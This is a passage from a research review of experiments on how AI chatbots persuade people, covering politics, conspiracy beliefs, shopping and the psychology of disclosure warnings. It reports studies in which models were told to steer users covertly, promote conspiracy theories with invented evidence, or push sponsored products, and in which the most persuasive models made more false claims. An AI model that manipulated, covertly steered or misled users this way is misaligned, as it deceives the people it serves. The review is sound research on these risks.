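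Everyone in these studies began unsure, with an average belief of about 55 out of 100, so the results don't show that a chatbot can convert a firm sceptic. People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, in both directions, while frequent AI users changed theirs less. Political identity and age didn't reliably predict how much people's beliefs changed.

In all of these experiments, researchers arranged the conversation. In the field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), persuasive conversations rarely came up naturally.

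### How long the changes lasted

When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people a month after they had talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained. In the election experiments, roughly a third remained after more than a month, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* has the longest follow-up. Five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 people rated the same policies again. The AI's effect among them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the remaining 0.4 could easily be chance. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, people received a new £1 bonus, and the researchers detected no remaining effect on donations.

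A single conversation seems to make a small but real change in people's opinions. Some of the effect lasted for months, which would be unlikely if people had only been saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

### Conversation against a printed message

Hackenburg and colleagues tested most of the likely causes of persuasion in the same set of experiments, so their estimates are fairly easy to compare. The table shows the size of the persuasion effect without each change and how much the change added.

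| Change | Added effect | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4o | 2.9 points | 6.1 points |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4.5 | 3.6 points | 6.9 points |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points | 8.3 points |
| Selecting the most persuasive draft reply, open models | 2.3 points | 7.3 points |
| Selecting the most persuasive draft reply, commercial models | 0.6 points | 9.8 points |
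| Training on past persuasive conversations | 0.3 points, not significant | 7.3 points |
| Ten times the computing power in training | 1.6 points | 10.6 points |
| Personal information about the user | 0.4 points | 8.5 points |

To measure how much conversation adds, the researchers gave some people a 200-word message written by the same model instead. The message produced about two-thirds of the effect of a full conversation. The rest could come from people being able to raise objections and get answers, from the conversation being longer and containing more arguments, or from both. An experiment could separate these explanations by having some people read a transcript of someone else's conversation.

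Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for interaction. In two studies of controversial US issues, interactive messages that encouraged people to think the subject through were "not clearly more persuasive than a generic message". Hackenburg and colleagues point out that earlier studies of this kind were smaller. A small study can easily miss an advantage of about three points, so the two results may be compatible. Akbulut and colleagues found that chats shifted policy opinions more than printed arguments did, which also favours conversation.

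### The number of claims

The best-supported explanation for why AI persuades people is that it gives them a lot of information. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. The basic instructions were only to be as persuasive as possible, while others were to use techniques such as storytelling or moral reframing, which means presenting an argument in terms of the listener's own moral values. Instructions to provide facts and evidence worked best. Moral reframing did worse than the basic instructions, as did deep canvassing, which relies on listening and exchanging personal experiences.

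The researchers also counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Instructions that produced more claims generally produced more persuasion, with a correlation of 0.77, and each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of opinion change. The correlation is very uncertain (interval 0.09 to 0.99) because there were only eight sets of instructions, but the same pattern appeared when the researchers changed the models and their training. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions and 75% among commercial models.

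These figures don't prove that the claims themselves changed people's minds, since a model told to use facts may also write longer replies or sound more authoritative. Lin and colleagues instead told some models to avoid facts and evidence. In Canada, a normal conversation in favour of the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre raised the share intending to vote for him by 7.2 percentage points, but one without facts raised it by only 2.5. The researchers found no significant difference between the two kinds of conversation for his rival, Mark Carney, or for votes in the first round of the Polish election. Facts therefore seem to help, but how much varies.

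*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports a test in which some of the AI models had to write at roughly the length and speed of elite debaters. The AI's replies normally averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. With these limits, the number of checkable claims per conversation dropped from about 37 to 12, and the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to an estimated zero, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6 points.

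People who talked to the restricted AI rated its arguments about 12 points weaker on a 100-point scale, and rated how much they had learned lower by a similar amount. The differences in how much they enjoyed the conversation and felt understood were only about half as large. This fits the idea that information accounted for most of the persuasion. The restriction also changed the number of words and the waiting time, so the comparison can't completely isolate the effect of claims. However, when the researchers analysed claims and words together, the number of claims was more closely associated with persuasion than the number of words.

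Each additional claim probably persuades less than the one before. Removing about 25 claims reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 points, or roughly 0.17 points per claim, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues estimated 0.3 points per claim from conversations with far fewer claims. The two studies counted claims differently, so the comparison is rough. We also don't know why the number of claims matters. Each claim might persuade people a little, a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that a given person finds convincing, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

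### Instructions, training and model size

A company can make an AI more persuasive by changing its training as well as its instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues trained some models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, but this barely helped. They also used more than 56,000 conversations to train a separate model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one this model scored highest.

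This selection method made a small, freely available model, Llama 3.1 8B, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. People can run many models of this size on a laptop, so persuasive AI isn't limited to the largest companies. The method helped commercial models much less. The researchers suggest that these models' drafts may have been too similar for the choice between them to matter much.

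The effect of model size is hard to study because companies train their largest models differently and keep the details secret. So the researchers took open models of different sizes and gave them the same conversational training. Each tenfold increase in computing power added about 1.8 points. Among commercial models, where training varied, the increase was only 0.3 points and could have been due to chance.

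Two versions of GPT-4o show how much a developer's training can matter. They were probably the same size, but in a direct comparison the March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a hundredfold increase in computing power would add slightly less, about 3.2 points. An update can evidently make an assistant considerably more persuasive, whether or not the company intended it.

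### Personal information, context and warmth

Studies disagree most about personalisation. Hackenburg and colleagues told some models the user's initial opinion and the reasons for it. They trained others on data that also included age, gender, party and other personal details, or used this information to select replies. No method added more than one point. The average gain was 0.4 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 0.6, so personalisation probably had a small but real effect.

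*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes a similar conflict within the research by Lin and colleagues. An analysis of three experiments suggested that personalisation was the most effective strategy, but nobody had assigned it at random. A further experiment that included a group without personalised answers found no significant difference between the groups. The Polish data may contain an exception. Among supporters of Rafał Trzaskowski, the supportive model raised the stated likelihood of voting by 4.4 points, and Lin and colleagues found that this effect was 5.2 points weaker without personalisation. This was one of many comparisons, so it needs repeating.

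*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), an earlier study led by Salvi, provides evidence on the other side. According to Yazan and colleagues, GPT-4 with personal information persuaded people more successfully than human opponents did on a wide range of political topics. But this result doesn't show how much the personal information contributed, since AI without any has also persuaded people better than human experts.

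Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as personalisation. A chatbot that starts with no information about its user can still tailor its case as the conversation goes on. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the gain from giving a model more information in advance, most of it fairly basic. An assistant with access to a year of conversations would have much more. Yazan and colleagues cite an argument by Teeny and Matz that personality and moral values are more useful for persuasion than demographic details, particularly when people don't consider their demographics important to who they are.

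Yazan and colleagues also tested whether a warm tone or references to the user's background make an assistant more persuasive. They invented a city that was considering a flood barrier, so that none of their 407 participants would already have an opinion. Participants read an expert recommendation to set aside money for the project's risks and decided whether to approve it. They then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts. Every version of the assistant used the same prepared arguments. The warm version added praise, greetings and emojis, while the contextualised version explained the issue through the person's job, studies or hobbies.

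The plain assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Warmth and references to the user's background each made the assistant less persuasive, but using both restored some of the lost effect. Neither had a detectable effect on the final decision. In every group, most people who had initially approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. No group reconsidered the decision without talking to an assistant, so we can't tell how many would have changed their minds anyway.

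These were rather crude versions of warmth and context. A friend's warmth involves more than emojis. The contextualised assistant announced that it would tailor its explanation to the person's background, which may have seemed forced. Still, the experiment shows that an assistant can lead people to reject expert advice without flattering them or knowing anything about them.

### More persuasion, less accuracy

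Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model with web access to check more than 466,000 claims from these conversations. It rated 81% of them as more accurate than not, and its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers.

However, accuracy usually fell when persuasion rose. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, its share of accurate claims dropped from 78% to 62%. The same version was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the August 2024 version, which was less persuasive. Under the most persuasive combinations of methods, the models made an average of 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across all conditions. That works out to about seven inaccurate claims in one of the most persuasive conversations and about one in an average conversation.

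The false claims don't seem to explain why these conversations were persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," said David Rand, one of the researchers, in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A model that has to produce 25 facts in a few minutes may run out of good ones and start using false ones.

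Lies are more useful when there is little honest evidence for a position. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its effect when promoting conspiracy theories fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, but it remained about as good at arguing against them. Part of the fall came from conversations in which the model didn't promote the theory, and often argued against it instead. But even when it did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64% of what it had been.

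The remaining effect shows that accurate statements can still mislead people. Only 5.9% of the model's relevant claims were clearly false under this instruction, but it could emphasise suspicious details and leave out the context that explained them. Fact-checking each sentence would miss this. In the election experiments, models spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful", as Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai note in a commentary quoted by Nature Asia.

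Developers can nevertheless make a difference. Costello and colleagues told four newer models to promote a conspiracy theory and allowed them to invent evidence. Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.6 usually complied, and between 41% and 89% of their claims were false. GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in most conversations, and only 3.6% of its claims were false. People who talked to GPT-5.2 ended up believing the theory 14 points less.

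### Why people struggle to check the claims

An AI that makes 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation produces one about every 23 seconds. Looking up a claim could easily take longer than that, and the reader also has to follow the argument and write replies. She could check a few claims, but wouldn't know which to choose.

People's impressions were little help in identifying falsehoods. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the share of inaccurate claims correlated only 0.05 with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. In the first conspiracy experiment, people rated the arguments for the theory as slightly stronger than those against it, and rated the two versions of the model as about equally unbiased.

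People did revise their beliefs when someone else checked the claims for them. After the conversations that promoted conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues told participants that the model had misled them and had another AI correct its false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. Participants received the disclosure and the corrections together, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the fall. The corrections also came immediately, whereas someone misled outside a study might never receive one.

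### What should carry over to products

Telling chatbots to persuade matters for products too. In the e-book experiment, it more than doubled how often people chose sponsored books. The conversational format may matter less. Nobody tested whether the chatbots' persuasive descriptions would have worked on an ordinary search page, but if shopping resembles politics, much of the effect might have remained.

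It's less clear that giving people many facts would help sell products, since Salvi and colleagues found that the chatbots' language was less analytical for sponsored books than for others. One reason may be that people can rarely tell from facts which novel they'll enjoy. Selling also differs from political persuasion, because a shopping chatbot can make one option look better by pointing out faults in the others, while a political chatbot argues for one position. Facts might matter more when someone is buying a laptop or insurance, but these experiments didn't test such purchases.

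In the petition experiments, the chatbots that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. The same may be true of sales, since buying is also an action. The AI that raised money for Save the Children used facts, but the researchers had told it to focus on what a donation would achieve. A sales chatbot might similarly do better with a few facts about what a product would do for the buyer than with a long list of specifications.

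Personal information could matter more for products than for politics, because a book that suits one reader may bore another, while the arguments for a tax are much the same for everyone. This would fit the link between personal tailoring and sponsored choices in the e-book experiment. We don't know whether differences in training matter as much in shopping as in politics, because that experiment was too small to detect a gap of three or four points between models, like the one between the two versions of GPT-4o.

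## Do the effects add up in everyday use?

Outside experiments, people choose what to discuss with a chatbot, so a persuasive one may rarely have a chance to persuade them. But people may use the same assistant every day and come to trust it, which could make it more persuasive over time.

Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built an AI assistant with web search, voice conversations and other features of commercial products, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. For four weeks, participants got to know the assistant by using it for tasks such as planning trips. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

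In August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups for the next eight weeks:

- In the covert group, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. It was to do this in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject came up naturally.
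- The control group used the assistant without these instructions.
- The overt group also used the ordinary assistant, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

The researchers gave covert persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm views on basic income, and the topic relates to everyday subjects such as jobs and money. The researchers also paid participants who held at least ten conversations in a week, for each week they did so.

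| | Eight weeks of covert arguments | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the assistant's side | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| 95% interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift in a hypothetical yes-or-no vote | 1 percentage point, not significant | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the passages on basic income | 54 words | 212 words |

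The covert effect was about a tenth the size of the overt one and only just distinguishable from zero. It was statistically significant on the test the researchers had registered in advance, which was only for movement towards the assistant's side. There was no sign in the weekly surveys that the effect was growing.

### Why the covert arguments did so little

Four in ten people in the covert group never had a conversation in which the assistant mentioned basic income. The figure would have been higher if the researchers hadn't encouraged people to discuss economics. After five weeks only a third of the group had encountered basic income, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

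Velez and colleagues conclude that covert political persuasion is limited because conversations offer few natural openings for it. Most political subjects would offer even fewer. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. A company could make its assistant raise politics more often, but users would then be more likely to notice.

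The shortage of openings explains only part of the gap between the two effects. The covert instructions raised the share of people who heard the assistant argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If those people had moved as much as people did after an overt conversation, the average shift would have been 0.36 × 0.51, or about 0.18 standard deviations. The actual shift was less than a fifth of that, so the arguments that reached people must have had little effect. This isn't surprising, since they were a sentence or two in a conversation about something else.

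Timing probably contributed too. People in the overt group gave their opinions straight after the conversation, while people in the covert group might have heard an argument weeks earlier. The covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people who'd had a conversation with a suitable opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 among those who'd had one in the previous week. The timing of these conversations wasn't randomized, but the pattern fits the fading that other researchers found after single conversations.

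A side test suggests that hidden instructions can work when a conversation is already about the subject they cover. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which they randomly instructed either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version shifted opinion by 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one, and the difference was still 0.10 three weeks later. After that, the estimates were mostly too small to distinguish from chance, and by nine weeks the effect was 0.03.

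We can't learn much about repeated persuasion from the main experiment, because the average person in the covert group had only 1.2 conversations in which the assistant argued its side. The third of participants expected to give the assistant the most openings to argue had 1.9 such conversations, compared with 0.8 for the bottom third, but were no more persuaded than the bottom third. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks after the first but dropped it because the effect was so small, so we don't know how long the effect lasted.

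### Whether shopping has the same limits

The shortage of openings is probably a much smaller obstacle in shopping, though this is an inference from how people shop, since the experiment was only about politics. Someone who asks an assistant which headphones to buy has raised the subject herself and wants a recommendation, so the assistant can discuss one pair at length without seeming to change the subject. She may also order that pair within minutes, before the assistant's influence fades. If she later changes her mind, she will still own the headphones unless she returns them.

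The e-book experiment had these features. Salvi and colleagues told the chatbots to guide people through the task "until a book is selected and the session ends." That instruction would be artificial in a political discussion, but it is fairly close to what a shopping assistant does.

A company could still lose customers by steering them. People in the covert group were slightly more likely than the control group to say the assistant was trying to persuade them, by 0.13 standard deviations. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they didn't trust it detectably less or send fewer messages during the eight weeks. A shopper who notices that an assistant keeps favouring one brand might stop using it.

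### What shoppers do after a recommendation

Browsing records suggest that people look up products that assistants recommend. Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *Straight to the Product*, matched people's conversations with five AI assistants to their visits to 20 large online retailers. Both researchers work for Scrunch AI, a company that tracks how brands appear in AI answers. Among people who had not visited a store in the week before their assistant named a specific product there, 2.07% visited the product's page within a day, compared with 0.02% in the same people's earlier weeks.

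Most recommendations therefore led to no visit, but people who did go to the store often looked at products the assistant had named. On days when they opened any product page there, 44% saw a product from their own conversation. When the researchers substituted another person's answer to a similar request, the match rate fell to 1.5%.

An earlier study, *From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026), covered brands that people had shown no recent interest in. In the week after an assistant recommended a brand, searches for it rose by 4.3 percentage points and visits to its retailer pages by 1.0 point. After a passing mention, they rose by 1.8 and 0.3 points. Neither study was a randomised experiment, so some people may already have had the product or brand in mind when they asked. The researchers also observed visits, not purchases.

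Shops see little of this influence in their records, and counting clicks on assistants' links would greatly underestimate it. In *Straight to the Product*, 89% of store visits after a recommendation showed no sign that the person had followed the assistant's link, and many people used a search engine instead. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) reports a similar pattern across the web, where only 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a recorded visit to another site, compared with 31.1% of Google searches.

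Two randomised field experiments did measure sales. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, studied 44,614 customers who contacted a large international online retailer with questions before buying. Some got an AI chatbot, and the others got an automatic message saying that no customer service was available. The chatbot raised sales by as much as 16.3%, with no sign of more returns or lower ratings. But we can't tell how much of this was persuasion, because customers with a question may buy more just because they got an answer.

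*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes a trial of a sales chatbot called Javo, run by the company that makes it. Between May and September 2026, the trial randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors across 100 websites to Javo, no chatbot, or a leading general-purpose model with the same product information, tools and interface as Javo. Revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no chatbot (interval 5.1% to 14.9%). Among people who used the chat, the share who bought, booked or became a qualified lead was 21.6% higher with Javo than with the general-purpose model.

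The comparison between the two chatbots is more informative about persuasion, because both could answer the same questions. Javo's training had favoured replies after which customers moved closer to buying. Training can therefore affect sales as well as political opinions, though it may have worked partly by making the chatbot better at finding out what customers needed. Both chatbots introduced themselves as AI, so the difference arose among people who had been told what they were talking to. The company has an interest in the result, which would be more convincing if an independent trial found the same.

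In both experiments the shop benefited from any sale, so the results don't show how often a chatbot can move customers from one product to another. To measure this, Iannelli and Ai propose randomising which of several suitable products an assistant names and seeing what people do next. No published field experiment seems to have done this and recorded what people bought.

### How people's reliance changes over weeks

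People often say they have acted on advice they asked an assistant for. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 UK adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a question about their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal question said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Even when the advice was high-stakes, more than 60% said they had followed it.

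Most participants reported following the advice, even though the researchers had told them to treat it with caution. There was no unwarned group for comparison, so we can't tell whether the warning stopped some of the others. The figures are also self-reported. Some people may have said they followed the advice because they thought the researchers hoped they would, or may have counted things they would have done anyway.

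Following the advice brought no clear benefit. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal question felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, but the difference was gone by the follow-up. One 20-minute conversation may be too little to change anyone's well-being. Still, the fact that people follow an assistant's advice is poor evidence that the advice is good for them.

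People may also become more receptive to a chatbot as they keep using it. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Over that time, participants felt closer to it, rated it more competent and useful, and reported following more of its advice, whether or not it had personal information about them. In two of the three groups, people also became less comfortable asking other people for advice. Everyone in the study talked to a chatbot, so we can't be sure that the conversations caused these changes.

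Results were more mixed in a longer experiment, in which 2,028 UK adults talked to an AI every weekday for four weeks (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). The researchers made some versions friendly and others cold and formal. At first people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People didn't find the friendly versions more helpful, yet they relied on them slightly more, for example by acting on their advice. Over the month, whichever version they used, people became sadder about ending the conversations, even though they felt less understood.

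Growing trust could make people easier to steer, but there is little direct evidence that it does. In the basic income experiment, the covert effect was 0.060 standard deviations among people who had trusted the assistant beforehand and 0.021 among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Four weeks is also a short time to get to know an assistant that people might use for years.

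*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that research on manipulation and persuasion has mostly studied single sessions, and that influence spread over many sessions is harder to detect. People may also behave differently when they know researchers are recording their conversations. No published experiment seems to have followed shoppers for months while an assistant steered them. Shoppers might come to rely on the assistant's recommendations, or they might notice the steering and stop using it.

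## Why should knowing about persuasion help, and why might it fail?

Psychologists began testing warnings about persuasion in the early 1960s, using speeches and printed messages. Several theories predict that a warned person will be harder to persuade, but for different reasons, so their predictions about which warnings should work also differ.

### Recognising a sales pitch

Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, argued that research on persuasion had overlooked persuasion knowledge, or what people know about persuaders' motives and tactics. Once a shopper realises that someone is trying to persuade her, she can work out what the persuader wants, reconsider what she has heard, and decide what to do. If a chatbot calls a novel slow, she no longer takes this as fact, because the chatbot may have been told to sell her a different one. According to *An Examination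 of Mediation*, people cope with persuasion in ways that suit their own goals, which needn't mean resisting it. Someone who wants a decent book for a flight may notice the sales pitch and take the book anyway.

Recognizing persuasion takes some effort. *Persuasion and attitude change*, a summary of marketing research, reports that Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani found in 2000 that whether people recognize it depends on how easily a selling motive comes to mind and how much mental capacity they have to spare. A warning can bring the motive to mind, but a shopper busy reading and typing replies may not have much attention left for it.

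### Forewarning and counterarguing

A warning also gives people time to prepare. Students who hear that a speaker will argue for a new compulsory exam can think of objections before the speech and look for flaws during it. In 1977, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo had people write down their thoughts between the warning and the message. These people ended up further from the speaker's position than people who received neither a warning nor a message.

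*Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined many such experiments. Across 17 studies, a warning reduced agreement with the message by 0.38 standard deviations (interval 0.28 to 0.48). But the message still had some effect. In seven studies, warned people agreed with it 0.21 standard deviations more than people who had received neither the warning nor the message.

Adding the two figures suggests an effect of about 0.59 without a warning, so a warning would remove roughly 64% of it. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different sets of studies. The 0.21 is also uncertain, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.61 when Wood and Quinn allowed for differences between studies.

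The effect of a warning depended heavily on whether people cared about the subject. Six experiments varied how much it mattered to them, for example by telling students that a new university policy would start either soon or years later. Warnings reduced agreement by 0.92 standard deviations when the subject mattered to people and by 0.01 when it didn't. In three experiments, including two of these six, some people did an unrelated task between the warning and the message, and for them the warning had no detectable effect. Both results make sense if warnings work by getting people to think of counterarguments.

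All of these messages opposed what people already believed. A voter who hears a case against her favourite policy faces the same kind of message, but a shopper choosing among five unfamiliar novels has no opinion to defend and few facts to argue back with. The result for subjects that don't matter much may be the better guide for the shopper.

### Reactance and inoculation

In his 1966 theory of reactance, Jack Brehm proposed that people value the freedom to make up their own minds and push back when someone threatens it. They don't need counterarguments to do this. A shopper who knows nothing about headphones might refuse the recommended pair only because she resents the pressure.

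Wood and Quinn found that warning people that someone intends to persuade them reduced persuasion by 0.45 standard deviations, while telling them only the speaker's subject and position reduced it by 0.42. If reactance were the main reason warnings work, the first kind of warning should have produced noticeably more resistance. They add that few of the experiments measured people's motives, so reactance may still have played a part.

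William McGuire's inoculation theory compares building resistance to persuasion to vaccination. Komissarov (2026) explains in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* that people first learn that their view is open to attack. They then meet a weakened version of the attack and practise answering it, so they have replies ready for the real one. Giving people more reasons to believe what they already believe protects them less. Komissarov argues that telling students AI makes mistakes is similarly weak protection, and that they need to experience being fooled by it, though this is still untested.

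Other researchers have used inoculation against misinformation by running 90-second videos about manipulation techniques in YouTube's advertising slots. The videos reached about 5.4 million users, and viewers became better at identifying manipulative content. But spotting a technique in a test is probably easier than resisting it in a conversation. Researchers could adapt the method for shoppers by showing them a chatbot that finds fault with every product but one and asking them to work out what the chatbot is doing.

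### How much should a buyer discount praise?

An example shows how much a warning should change the mind of a buyer who reasons perfectly. She thinks products A and B are equally likely to be the better one. An honest adviser praises A 80% of the time if it is better and 20% of the time if it isn't. A paid adviser always praises A. The adviser praises A, and she has to decide how much more likely this makes it that A is better.

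Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, compares how likely the praise would be in each case. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the adviser is a paid one. If A is better, the chance of hearing praise is the average of 80% and 100%, or 90%. If A is worse, it is the average of 20% and 100%, or 60%. Her belief that A is better should therefore be:

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%

The same calculation works for other chances of payment. The last column gives the share of the adviser's original 30-point effect that disappears.

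| Chance that the adviser is a paid one | Belief that A is better, after praise | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 0% |
| 20% | 70% | 33% |
| 50% | 60% | 67% |
| 100% | 50% | 100% |

A vague warning that some advisers take money can make the buyer only partly suspicious, so the praise should still influence her. If she settles on 60% and the adviser is paid, her belief is 10 points too high. She would correct less if she didn't know which product a paid adviser would promote. If A and B were equally likely, her belief after praise for A would be 65%.

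The same suspicion makes her reject honest advice. Suppose A costs more, so she will buy it only if she is at least 70% sure it is better. An honest adviser's praise should make her 80% sure, but she is only 60% sure and doesn't buy it. A stronger general warning would protect her better from paid advisers but make this mistake more common. She can avoid both errors only by finding out whether her adviser is honest or paid. Sah and Feiler (2020) use the term "disclosure penalty" for the trust that advisers can lose by revealing a conflict of interest, even if their advice is good.

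### Why people may correct too little

Real shoppers, unlike the buyer in the example, don't know exactly how a paid adviser behaves. In the doctoral dissertation *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain points out that people can use a disclosure only if they can estimate how much the adviser's interest has affected the advice and correct for it.

Daylian Cain and Don Moore tested whether warnings reduce the influence of a suggested figure. They asked 112 students questions such as how many people live in the United States, and before each answer showed them a figure that was 50% too high or too low. They told some students that the figure came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, and others that the person wanted them to answer too low. A third group read that the person "may have been trying" to influence them, and a fourth that the figures were random. The students' answers followed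 the suggested figures, even though more accurate answers improved their chances of winning $100. The type of warning made no significant difference, but with only about 28 students per warning, if the groups were equal, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

A shopper faces a harder problem, because the advice she gets isn't a single number she can adjust. She can take a chatbot's praise less seriously, but this won't tell her which drawbacks the chatbot left out. Even experts struggle to correct for bias. *The impact of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John et al., 2019) reports a randomised trial at a medical journal in which telling reviewers about authors' conflicts of interest had no effect on how they rated the papers. According to Carnegie Mellon University, most of the reviewers strongly believed they could correct for such conflicts, but they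 usually couldn't explain how.

A warning may also give people no new information. In the buyer's case, learning that her adviser is an AI would give her no evidence about whether someone is paying for its praise. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) cites research on sponsored Facebook posts suggesting that disclosures add little when the intention to persuade is already obvious.

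People can believe a warning and still think it applies to someone else. Communication researchers use the term "third-person effect" for the tendency to think that persuasion influences other people more than oneself. People can make the same exception for an adviser they trust. *The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, cites earlier research showing that many patients accept that conflicts of interest might affect doctors in general, but few can imagine them affecting their own doctor. Someone who has used the same AI assistant for a year might make that exception for it.

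Repeated warnings may stop working as people get used to them, which psychologists call habituation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr raise this as a possible limit on their results, since their participants had only one conversation. Ignoring a familiar warning can also be reasonable. If the same warning appears in every conversation, it doesn't help a shopper tell which recommendations someone has paid for.

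### When disclosure backfires

Disclosing a conflict of interest can also change how the adviser behaves. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked students to estimate the value of coins in jars. The estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for accuracy. Advisers examined the jars closely and suggested a value. Some advisers earned more when the estimator's answer was accurate, and others when it was too high. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

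| What the adviser earned more for | Average advice | Average estimate | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate, disclosed | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 |
| A high estimate, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 |
| A high estimate, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 |

When the experimenters disclosed the conflict, advisers raised their suggestions by another $4. Estimators moved only about $2.50 further from the advice, and that change could have been due to chance. Their average estimate was almost exactly right, but individual estimates were further from the truth.

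Cain and colleagues suggest that the advisers may have exaggerated because they expected estimators to discount what they said, and that they may also have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned.

Later studies cast doubt on parts of this account. *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) found that deceptive advice and mistrust were equally common with and without disclosure, and that advisers didn't think disclosure made deception more acceptable. In 2019 Sunita Sah repeated a follow-up study by the original team, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011). Like them, she found little or no sign that disclosure made recipients less accurate or led them to discount the advice more. The evidence that disclosure leaves people worse off in this kind of task is therefore weak, but there is also little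 sign that it protects them.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can also pressure people to follow the advice. Sah and colleagues had members of the public in Pittsburgh choose between two dice games, one with clearly better prizes. In two of the three groups, advisers won a prize only if the other person chose the worse game. When advisers recommended the worse game without revealing their interest, 53% of people followed the advice. When they revealed it, 81% did, even though people trusted the advice less. People felt uncomfortable refusing and wanted to help the adviser. *Insinuation anxiety* describes a related pressure, the worry that rejecting advice will look like accusing the adviser of bias.

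In other cases disclosure makes an adviser more convincing. A patient whose doctor mentions funding from a drug company might think the doctor is being unusually open, or must know a lot about the drug.

These effects may be weaker with chatbots. Guilt doesn't keep a chatbot from exaggerating, so it has no guilt for disclosure to ease, and in the e-book experiment the chatbots used nearly the same tactics with and without labels. However, a company that expected shoppers to discount labelled advice could tell its chatbot to push harder. Shoppers probably also feel less pressure to please a chatbot than a person in front of them. Sah and colleagues found less pressure when people decided in private or learned of the conflict from someone other than the adviser, so a notice outside the chat may be safer than a disclosure by the chatbot.

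### What the theories predict about each notice

| Theory | Identity label | General warning | Intent disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
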